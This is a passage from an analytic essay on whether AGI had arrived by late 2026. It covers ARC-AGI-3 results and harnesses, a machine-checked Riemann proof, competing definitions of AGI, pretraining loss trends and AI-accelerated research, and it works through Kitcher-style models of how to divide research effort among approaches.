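Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the version of Chollet's test made of small interactive worlds. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

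The setups differ in their harness, which is the software around a model. A harness controls which tools the model can use and what text it sees at each step. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it replaces a long history with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

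| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same in every run, so the differences between the columns came from the software. In the top row, where reasoning was set to none, the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Those runs should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from the better handling of long histories.

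OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public worlds rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained. Because the standard harness removes something the models have learned to rely on, the test may exaggerate how much retained reasoning matters. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and thinks a real AGI should be able to cope with it.

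Better software explains only part of the year's progress. On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on that harness and 100% on the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness.

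The number of moves Astra needed may matter more than its score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as its human baseline. With its reasoning preserved, Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the levels. Following Chollet, it defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met the efficiency part of that definition in these worlds.

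ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the test's worlds have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet's formula also divides by a system's prior knowledge, which counting moves doesn't measure, and Astra had been trained on far more text than any person could read.

### Superhuman mathematics and ordinary driving

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with Claude over about six weeks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that it first appeared without a human-readable paper. It was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library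 confirmed the proof the next day.

Two days after the release, Elon Musk wrote that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself anywhere in all conditions (level 5 self-driving), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista reports that he also said robots can't match what an 8-year-old can do without training.

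The two men were talking about different things. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas separates how intelligent a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but not very good at anything. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows extraordinary ability in one field, while LeCun's examples concern breadth. His examples are a good answer to Musk but count for less against a claim about intellectual tasks, since a person who can't move is still generally intelligent. His point about learning to drive in 20 hours is harder to dismiss, because learning quickly is an intellectual ability whatever the skill. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet.

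Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defined AGI on his blog One Useful Thing as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He gave Claude Fable 5.2 several hard assignments and still found gaps in its performance. It turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console with six games on the first try, without public instructions. It also wrote a study of what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Mollick thought the study was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to register its plan before looking at the data, but it did not do so properly.

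Fable also rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable did not detect any of these problems itself, but each took minutes to fix once Mollick had pointed it out. He called the result "Jagged AGI", meaning almost AGI, with weak spots that are hard to predict.

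Most of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived comes from the definitions:

| Who | What counts as AGI | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks | Reached by the first large language models |
| Brockman | Whatever most people would accept | Reached, or about to be |
| Huang | No definition given in September | Reached |
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks | Almost |
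| ARC Prize | Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it | Not claimed |
| Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage | At least eight of ten demanding tasks, as strong evidence | Not reached |
| LeCun, judging by his examples | Also learns physical skills as quickly as young people do | Not reached |

Mollick's definition is closest to the usual meaning, though it leaves out work with other people. By that standard "almost" seems right.

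### One agent, counted twice

The systems in these arguments are mostly agents, meaning that they carry out a task over many steps. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks one to find out why some customers pay the wrong tax. Six parts contribute to the answer:

- Prediction training supplies most of what the agent knows, such as programming languages and how sales taxes work.
- Reinforcement learning makes it pursue a result. It runs a test, sees that the test fails and tries something else.
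- Written reasoning lets it work through the problem in steps, for example by noticing that the errors affect only orders with two addresses.
- Tools let it open the shop's files and run the shop's program.
- Memory, often just a file of notes, keeps what it found an hour earlier.
- The harness passes the model's requests to the tools, adds the results to the text the model sees, and summarises that text when it gets too long.

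OpenAI's chief scientist counts all this as essentially one idea. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the other methods mostly draw on the intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a similar account, in which pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

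The history of written reasoning is good evidence for this view. Once prediction training had produced a model as good as GPT-4, developers found that it could usefully reason in writing, without anyone having to build a reasoning component. Today's reasoning models followed from that discovery. Memory turned out to be simple too. Brockman told Stratechery that two years earlier people would have said an agent needed to take in enormous amounts of text at once, but that letting it write things down went "unreasonably far". He also said that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions for its models on the right way to do things, and that many of these now make Astra worse. Sutton's bitter lesson would predict this, since the instructions were human knowledge built in by hand.

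These parts can be split into a longer list. Prediction training includes the next-word objective, the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and better text filters. Reinforcement learning uses both human rankings and problems with checkable answers. Written reasoning, tools, notes and compaction bring the total to ten ideas, not counting the engineering that keeps 100,000 chips working together.

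OpenAI's own figures are the best evidence against the view that general intelligence came from one core idea. Pachocki's post gives the loss of the company's models after prediction training alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out that this loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, yet the finished models, including o3, improved enormously in that time. If prediction training alone determined capability, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 should have been about equally capable. Pachocki concedes part of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the limits he sees in the measure, including that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the loss.

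Two core ideas therefore seem to be the fewest that fit the evidence: learning to predict, then learning from reward. Written reasoning, tools and notes look more like ways to use the resulting model. They are still necessary in practice, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but someone who already had the model could add them in months.

### If this is the first AGI

If historians eventually decide that Astra, or something like it, was the first AGI, the main ideas behind it would be old. Turing proposed training machines with rewards and punishments in 1950, researchers were training neural networks to predict words long before GPT-1, and the transformer dates from 2017. The majority McCarthy described in 2007 would have been right that a fundamental idea was missing, if the transformer counts as one. Most respondents to the AAAI survey would have been wrong to doubt current approaches, unless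 they meant pre-training alone.

Nobody would have needed a theory of intelligence. Pachocki himself describes prediction training as harder to interpret than ordinary software. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asked whether people looking back from AGI would find any key insights, or only a long grind. They would find a few, but most would date from years before anyone noticed that the machine was general.

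Counting only two ideas would also understate the role of the competing approaches, because several of them reappeared inside the trained model. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar worlds into compact symbolic models, with logical rules and a shorthand of its own. One of its notes recorded that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), empty-handed and facing west. Newell and Simon would have called this an expression that designates something. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and then modelled the moving guards. That is close to what LeCun wants from a world model and to the programs Chollet wants a machine to write. As far as anyone has reported, nobody built these methods into Astra separately, so their inventors may have been wrong about how to build an intelligent system even if they correctly described what one does.

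By LeCun's or Bach's definition, the first AGI does not exist yet, so none of this settles whether it will come from one idea or many. The ideas behind it could still include one that lets a machine learn to drive in 20 hours. Even if the present route produced the first AGI, that would not show that it was the only route or the cheapest.

### Whether the present route is slowing

Reports that scaling had stopped working began in late 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment with GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, and notes that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. It says this looked like a pause because companies lacked the chips for a much larger run and had found cheaper ways to improve their models, mainly through reinforcement learning.

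The figures that Pachocki published on November 22, 2026 support that reading. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

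A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

The sevenfold figure may be unreliable because the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the measurement may have produced the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some early progress and make the later speed-up look larger than it was. But that change came too early to explain the bend in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 model on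 the same sample and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so at least one other company has reached a similar level.

Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* says the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Writing code may not have been what held the research back. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

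METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that estimate very uncertain. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't check the analysis, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

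None of these sources shows the present route slowing in 2026. They disagree about how much it has sped up and why.

### Who finds the next idea

For most of this history, the argument over a missing idea was about which people might have it. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the present methods could lead to AGI even if they are insufficient on their own, by producing a system that finds what they lack. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a loop in which clever ideas reduce a model's loss, and models with lower loss are better at coming up with clever ideas.

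In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he also thinks simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could bring an avalanche of basic advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

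Pre-training is a promising subject for an AI researcher because the loss provides a score for every idea. An agent can change the network, train a small version and check whether the loss falls, much as it can use Lean to check a proof. But written reasoning, one of the most valuable discoveries of the past few years, does not lower the loss at all, so an agent that judged ideas only by the loss would have rejected it. Such an agent might also reject a way to keep learning after release or to learn to drive in 20 hours. Small tests can undervalue ideas whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, and large tests need many chips, however clever the researcher is.

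An idea found this way might work before anybody understood it. The Riemann proof is a recent precedent. Its first version ran to 17 million lines, far too long for a person to read, and Luke Sernau and collaborators later cut it to about 76,000. A new learning method might similarly arrive as a large, disorganized set of changes that works, and people might later find a short principle that explains it, or find that there is none.

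AI's rapid progress in mathematics has already changed some forecasts. In November, Shane Legg, who defined universal intelligence with Hutter, brought forward a prediction he had held for nearly twenty years. On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade.

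Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla constants, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up AI research enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than Patel's, so the ten-year gap between their dates overstates their disagreement. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about how closely other work resembles mathematics, where an agent can try thousands of ideas and a computer can check with certainty, and with little computation, which ones are right.

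## How to divide research effort under each answer

Governments, investors and laboratory directors have to divide money, chips and people among approaches to AGI before anyone knows which is right. Economists and philosophers have studied choices like this since the 1950s, mostly for research on weapons, molecules and diseases. Their models are simple enough to work through by hand, and the division they imply depends on what AGI turns out to need.

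### Parallel projects

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, who advised the US Air Force, thought it could be efficient to start several competing projects at once while they were still cheap. Nelson (1959) modeled this idea mathematically in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, and a journal article followed in 1961. He thought parallel projects made most sense when the air force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

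Some invented figures show why the price of a prototype matters. A finished system will cost either $400 million or $600 million, with equal chances, and only a prototype can reveal which. If a prototype costs $10 million, a buyer who builds one should expect to pay 10 + 500 = $510 million in all. A buyer who builds two can choose the cheaper design, and ends up with an expensive one only a quarter of the time:

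2 × 10 + ¾ × 400 + ¼ × 600 = $470 million

Four prototypes bring the total down to $452.5 million, and a fifth costs more than it saves. But if each prototype cost $100 million, the buyer should build only one.

Nelson thought it could even be worthwhile to develop several systems completely, test them all and then put one into production. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when success would bring larger benefits and when each approach is less likely to work. AGI seems to meet both conditions.

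The argument assumes that cheap early work reveals which approach is best, which may not hold for AI. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, so researchers would have underestimated it from a small prototype. If the same is true of the next important idea, an informative prototype might cost almost as much as the finished system.

### Ten teams and two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everybody agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they have not yet found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but as a group they would have done better to put a few people on the less promising method.

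The same thing can happen with ten teams that want to build AGI. Suppose there is a known approach, which is 70% likely to be the right one, and a rival, which is right otherwise. Each team on the right approach succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Teams on the wrong approach never succeed. If n teams choose the known approach, the chance that at least one team succeeds is

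0.7 × (1 − 0.8^n) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^(10 − n))

where 0.8^n is the chance that n teams on the right approach all fail. The second column of the table gives the results. The other two columns assume that an approach produces nothing unless at least eight teams work on it.

| Known approach / rival | No minimum | Known approach needs eight teams | Both need eight teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
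| 9 / 1 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.606 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.583 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.700 | 0.146 | 0 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.672 | 0.202 | 0 |

With no minimum, the best split is seven to three. A tenth team on the known approach raises the chance of success by only 0.019, because the other nine will probably succeed without it if the approach is right. The first team on the rival adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.060. Kitcher derived a general formula for cases like this:

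best n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Here, N is the number of teams, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the first and second approaches are right, respectively, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra effort. In the example, e^(−k) is 0.8, so k is about 0.223 and the formula gives 6.9.

With no minimum, ten teams would have to be about 88% confident in the known approach before they all chose it. Twenty teams would have to be almost 99% confident, since the twentieth team on one approach adds very little. A large field therefore needs a much better reason than a small one to put everybody on the same approach.

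The best split also depends on whether an approach needs a minimum number of teams. If only the known approach needs eight of the ten teams, the best split is eight to two. If both approaches need eight, ten teams can't support both, so all of them should take the known one. Kitcher found the same pattern with a smoother curve, in which progress is slow until an approach has enough people, then fast, then slow again. People should divide between two methods when there are enough of them to realise the full potential of both, and all work on the better one when there are too few to do that for even one.

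The example assumes that teams on the same approach fail independently. Real teams read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so an extra team on a crowded approach probably adds even less than it does in the example.

### What happens when teams want credit

Most researchers choose their own approach, so Kitcher asked how they would divide themselves among the options. He imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize, and assumed that if a method works, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning. A chemist might then leave a crowded method for one with fewer competitors. Kitcher showed that under some conditions these selfish chemists come very close to the best division and do better than chemists who care only about finding the truth.

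The ten teams do not meet those conditions. If all ten take the known approach and share its expected credit equally, each can expect 0.625 ÷ 10 = 0.0625. If one team switched to the rival, it would expect only 0.060, so no team switches. The best split, with seven teams on the known approach and three on the rival, doesn't last. Each rival team expects 0.049 but could get 0.073 by switching, so the rival teams switch one after another until all ten are on the known approach.

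This lowers the chance of success from 0.700 to 0.625 because each team chooses an approach by its share of the credit, while the group benefits only from what the team adds. The tenth team on the known approach adds 0.019 to the chance of success but receives 0.0625 in credit, most of which would otherwise have gone to the other nine. On the rival approach, it would add 0.060 and receive the same amount in credit.

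Kitcher's optimistic result holds only if a small group can give a method nearly its full chance of success, a condition he states in a footnote. Three teams that each succeed with probability 0.2 fall well short of this, because all three fail 51% of the time even if the rival approach they are working on is right. If each team on the right approach succeeded with probability 0.9, a seven-to-three split would be stable.

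A funder could restore the best split by giving more credit for success with the rival approach. If that success earned 1.6 times as much credit, three teams would move to the rival and stay there. Another remedy, which Kitcher suggested for methods that need a minimum number of people, is to let laboratory directors take their students with them when they switch. That would fail in the ten-team example, because three teams that moved together would still expect only 0.049 each in credit.

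The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which Kitcher defended as an idealisation. People in AI clearly disagree about them, and this may be useful, because those who think the rival approach is more likely to work will choose it without any extra reward. Continental drift is one of Kitcher's examples. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory. Kitcher thought their stubbornness was good for geology, whether or not it was reasonable.

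In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, and someone who was a week away gets almost none. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this rule as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it works especially well where a second success, such as discovering the same molecule again, adds little to the first, which is normal in science.

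The rule does not stop the ten teams from crowding onto the known approach. If teams on the same approach are equally fast, each has the same chance of being first, so they still share the expected credit equally. The rule also fits companies less well than scientists. A company that builds a comparable model four months after its rival can still sell it, so copying is better rewarded in the AI industry than in chemistry.

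Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models and preferred to picture research as exploring a landscape, which Weisberg describes on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each point is an approach, its height is how much the approach would yield, and scientists learn the heights only by exploring. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates followers, who go where others have been, and mavericks, who avoid those places. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and a mixture of the two was best in many fields. This model seems closer to the search for a missing idea, where nobody can list the approaches in advance, let alone assign them probabilities.

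### Temporary diversity

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied what happens when researchers learn from one another's results, using stomach ulcers as his example. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used an unsuitable stain. On the usual account, doctors believed him and gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory turned out to be right, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

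*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes how Zollman's simulations work. Doctors choose between two treatments, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, without knowing which is better. In each round, every doctor uses the treatment they think is better, then updates that opinion based on their own results and any that colleagues share with them. If unlucky results lead every doctor to drop the better treatment, they stop collecting the evidence that would correct them.

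In Zollman's 2010 version, groups in which each doctor heard from only a few colleagues learned more slowly but reached the right answer more often, because one doctor's misleading results did not reach everybody at once. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect. But when the doctors were both poorly connected and stubborn, they did not agree on the better treatment within the 10,000 rounds of the simulation. Zollman concluded that a group benefits from diversity only for a time.

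Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with many other settings. Less communication helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a tiny difference between the treatments. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. The reason is fairly clear from Zollman's own figures, in which the better treatment cures an average of one more person per batch of 1,000 patients, while chance alone typically shifts the number of cures by about 16. If the better treatment worked 60% of the time, it would cure 100 more people, and one batch would usually show which treatment was better.

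The history may be wrong too. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, used software to analyse the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Attempts to reproduce earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed, and surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which too much communication harmed research.

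The early scaling advice that led laboratories to train oversized language models might be an example of a mistake that spread through publication, though DeepMind's correction spread the same way.

Pöyhönen (2017) found in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* that diversity helped only on sufficiently difficult problems. Building AGI is difficult, but the difficulty that matters in Zollman's model is telling which of two options is better. This is fairly easy for pre-training methods, because a developer can compare their loss, so laboratories lose little by sharing results early. It is much harder for theories of intelligence, so it may help if some researchers don't hear too soon that everyone else has given up on the theory they are pursuing.

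### One AI adviser for everybody

Researchers now often ask an AI what to try next, and many ask the same few models. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) used a simulation to test when this would help.

The simulated community has 100 research teams. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. The AI can advise on ten of them, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to design a study with patients. In the main runs, the value of each choice depends on nine others. In every round, a team copies its most successful neighbour, changes one choice within its own expertise, or asks the AI. It keeps a change only if its results improve. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the outcomes with those of the same community without AI.

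The first kind of adviser recommends that everyone do whatever the most successful team is currently doing in the AI's half of the problem. In drug research, it might recommend that team's method of screening chemicals. The method could be excellent for that team but useless for one that tests its drugs on a different animal.

This adviser helped only if teams did not consult it too often and the two halves of the problem were nearly separate, with at least 80% of the dependencies inside one half or the other. When that share was 70% or lower, the adviser made little difference or did harm. It reduced the diversity of strategies by about 25% on average. Communities whose teams had broad expertise often gained at first but finished worse off than they would have without AI, because everyone had settled on a mediocre strategy too early.

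Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. An adviser that picked at random from the top tenth of teams still helped only when the halves were nearly separate. An adviser that looked at a team's whole strategy and recommended the single best change helped across a much wider range of problems. Teams did better still if they spent more effort on the half the AI couldn't advise on.

The successful adviser is highly idealised, since it knows a team's full strategy and exactly what each change would achieve. A version that sometimes made mistakes performed only slightly worse. But the teams also recognise bad advice at once, while real researchers may need years. They don't compete for credit, and they all have equal access to the AI. For AI research in particular, it also matters that the harmful adviser can only pass on what some team is already doing, whereas current models can propose things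 nobody has tried. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much today's models narrow research, but better evidence that advice fitted to each project does less harm than one recommendation for everybody.

### If the route is already known

Someone who thinks the present recipe will reach AGI should want concentrated compute. Dividing GPT-6 Astra's chips equally among ten teams would probably have produced ten weaker models. The third column of the table shows this case, in which the known approach needs eight teams before it yields anything.

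Even so, the best split in that column leaves two teams on the rival. A believer in scaling should put everything into it only if scaling is very likely to be right, or if the rival also has a minimum budget larger than the money left over. An extra team on a cheap rival takes little from the main effort.

Concentration is also different from having several companies do the same thing. Some duplication is worthwhile because one company may succeed where another fails. But in the model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, competing firms can duplicate far more than is useful. If each attempt needs a large share of the world's best chips, a few nearly identical training runs could use up the chips needed for a single, much larger run. But a single run would have no independent check, and the two years that laboratories spent training oversized networks suggest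 that even the best ones need that check.

Google DeepMind has tried to avoid choosing. In a December 2025 interview with Hannah Fry on the company's own podcast, Demis Hassabis said that about half its effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. An even split suits that expectation. Suppose AGI needs one success from the teams that scale and another from the teams looking for new ideas, and each team succeeds with probability 0.2. Then

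five to five: 0.672 × 0.672 = 0.45

seven to three: 0.790 × 0.488 = 0.39

ten to none: 0.893 × 0 = 0

An even split would also be right if either route could be enough alone and both were equally likely to work. That is close to the 50/50 chance Hassabis gave scaling in July 2025. But half the effort could mean half the staff or half the chips. A laboratory could assign half its researchers to new ideas and still use nearly all its compute for scaling.

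### If an idea is missing

If AGI depends on one idea that nobody has found yet, research effort is better divided among many small groups, because nobody knows which idea to pursue and adding people to any one idea soon helps little. The groups also need time. A team with a 2% chance of success each year has an 18% chance over ten years, but only a 4% chance if its funder closes it after two.

Founders who own part of the new investor-backed research companies stand to gain far more from a successful rival to language models than employees would gain from one more improvement to an existing model. Their ownership works like the larger prize that kept three of the ten teams on the rival. This funding is less suited to long research, since investors eventually want a product, and a single fashionable idea can attract most of the money.

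Small groups also struggle to prove that an idea works if its advantage appears only at scale. A sensible arrangement might be to give many groups modest budgets and let the most promising few run large tests on shared chips. Somebody would still have to judge early which ideas were the most promising.

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal usually don't look like the goal, so people who choose steps by how close they seem to get, as most people do, will reject the right ones. In an experiment they published in 2011, a program evolved simulated robots to get through a maze in which the direct route led to dead ends. The program solved the maze in 3 of 40 attempts when it favoured robots that finished closest to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it favoured robots that ended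 up somewhere new, regardless of where the exit was.

The history of AI gives them some support. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and Google's researchers built the transformer for translation. A funder in 2005 who wanted AGI would have had no obvious reason to pay for better video game graphics.

But a small maze has a limited number of places to go, so a program that keeps looking for new ones will eventually find the exit. There is no such limit on possible research projects, and most new ones lead nowhere. Once the parts existed, people with a definite goal also made rapid progress by lowering one number, the loss. Stanley and Lehman's argument is a good reason to fund some curious people without asking how their work leads to AGI, but it doesn't help much in deciding which ones.

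### If the question is conceptual

If David Deutsch is right that AGI depends on solving a problem in philosophy, more chips will not solve it. Philosophers are cheap by comparison. The $5 billion that Nvidia reportedly put into Safe Superintelligence would pay a thousand of them $200,000 a year each for 25 years.

Kitcher's paper includes a model for dividing people between two theories. Let q₁ be the chance that the better-supported theory is true and q₂ the chance that the other one is. If everybody works on the first, they gain u₁ if it is true and lose u₁ if it is false. If they divide, they gain a smaller amount, u₂, provided the true theory overcomes its present difficulties, which happens with probability p. Otherwise they gain nothing. Dividing is better when

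p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

With the invented values p = 0.3, u₂ = 0.8 and u₁ = 1, the left side is 0.24, so the researchers should divide their effort unless the better-supported theory has at least a 62% chance of being true. No theory of what intelligence is, including Deutsch's, Hutter's and Wang's, has close to that much support, so on these figures philosophers should keep working on several.

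Kitcher assumed that a theory which overcomes all its difficulties is correct, and he called this assumption very optimistic. His molecule story also assumes that everyone can recognise a right answer. That is reasonable in chemistry, but philosophers can defend a false theory for centuries, and people would not agree on who had won a prize for solving the problem of intelligence. A theory can also be precise without helping engineers, as with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

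Theorists therefore probably need to work near people who build AI systems, so that their theories have to predict what a system will or won't be able to do. This would also help if Deutsch is wrong and the builders reach AGI first.

### If progress comes from many small insights

Robin Hanson's view has nearly the opposite consequences for secrecy. He pointed out that a small team could pull far ahead only if AGI depends on a few large insights. If it depends on thousands of small ones, no team will find more than a fraction of them.

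Suppose there are 100 improvements to be found, each of which makes training 5% more efficient, and ten companies find ten each. A company that uses only its own improvements becomes 1.05^10, or about 1.6, times as efficient. If they all share, each becomes 1.05^100, or about 130, times as efficient. Real improvements overlap, so the true difference would be smaller, but companies would still lose a lot of efficiency by not sharing. If a single insight made training 130 times as efficient, the company that found it would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

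If AGI depends on many small insights, a broad industry whose members publish, change jobs and buy from one another has an advantage over any single project. A government that wanted AGI sooner would then do better to support training, shared tools and open research than to back one laboratory. People could worry less about a single project taking over the world, but no less about what the industry as a whole builds.

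Small improvements are also the hardest to tell from chance, and Zollman found that fast communication can mislead researchers in such cases. The danger seems slight here because laboratories can repeat a small test many times, and wrongly adopting one 5% improvement does little harm.

The measurements described earlier point to a mixture of large and small insights. Google published the largest, the transformer, and so did not gain a lasting lead from it, but it might not publish the next large insight.

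### Whether AGI should be the goal

All these arguments rest on the assumption that people want AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a bad guiding goal for the field and describes six traps. A shared word gives a false impression of agreement. A vague goal makes claims hard to test. Definitions that look technical hide value judgements. The field may settle on a goal because of money or luck, as in a reported agreement under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Promising a general system lets developers put off deciding what it is for. Most people have no say, partly because few institutions can afford the necessary compute.

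Some researchers want the field to set many specific goals, involve more disciplines and more of the people its work affects, and spread compute more evenly among approaches. Studies that found AI research had already narrowed by 2020 give some support to the last recommendation.

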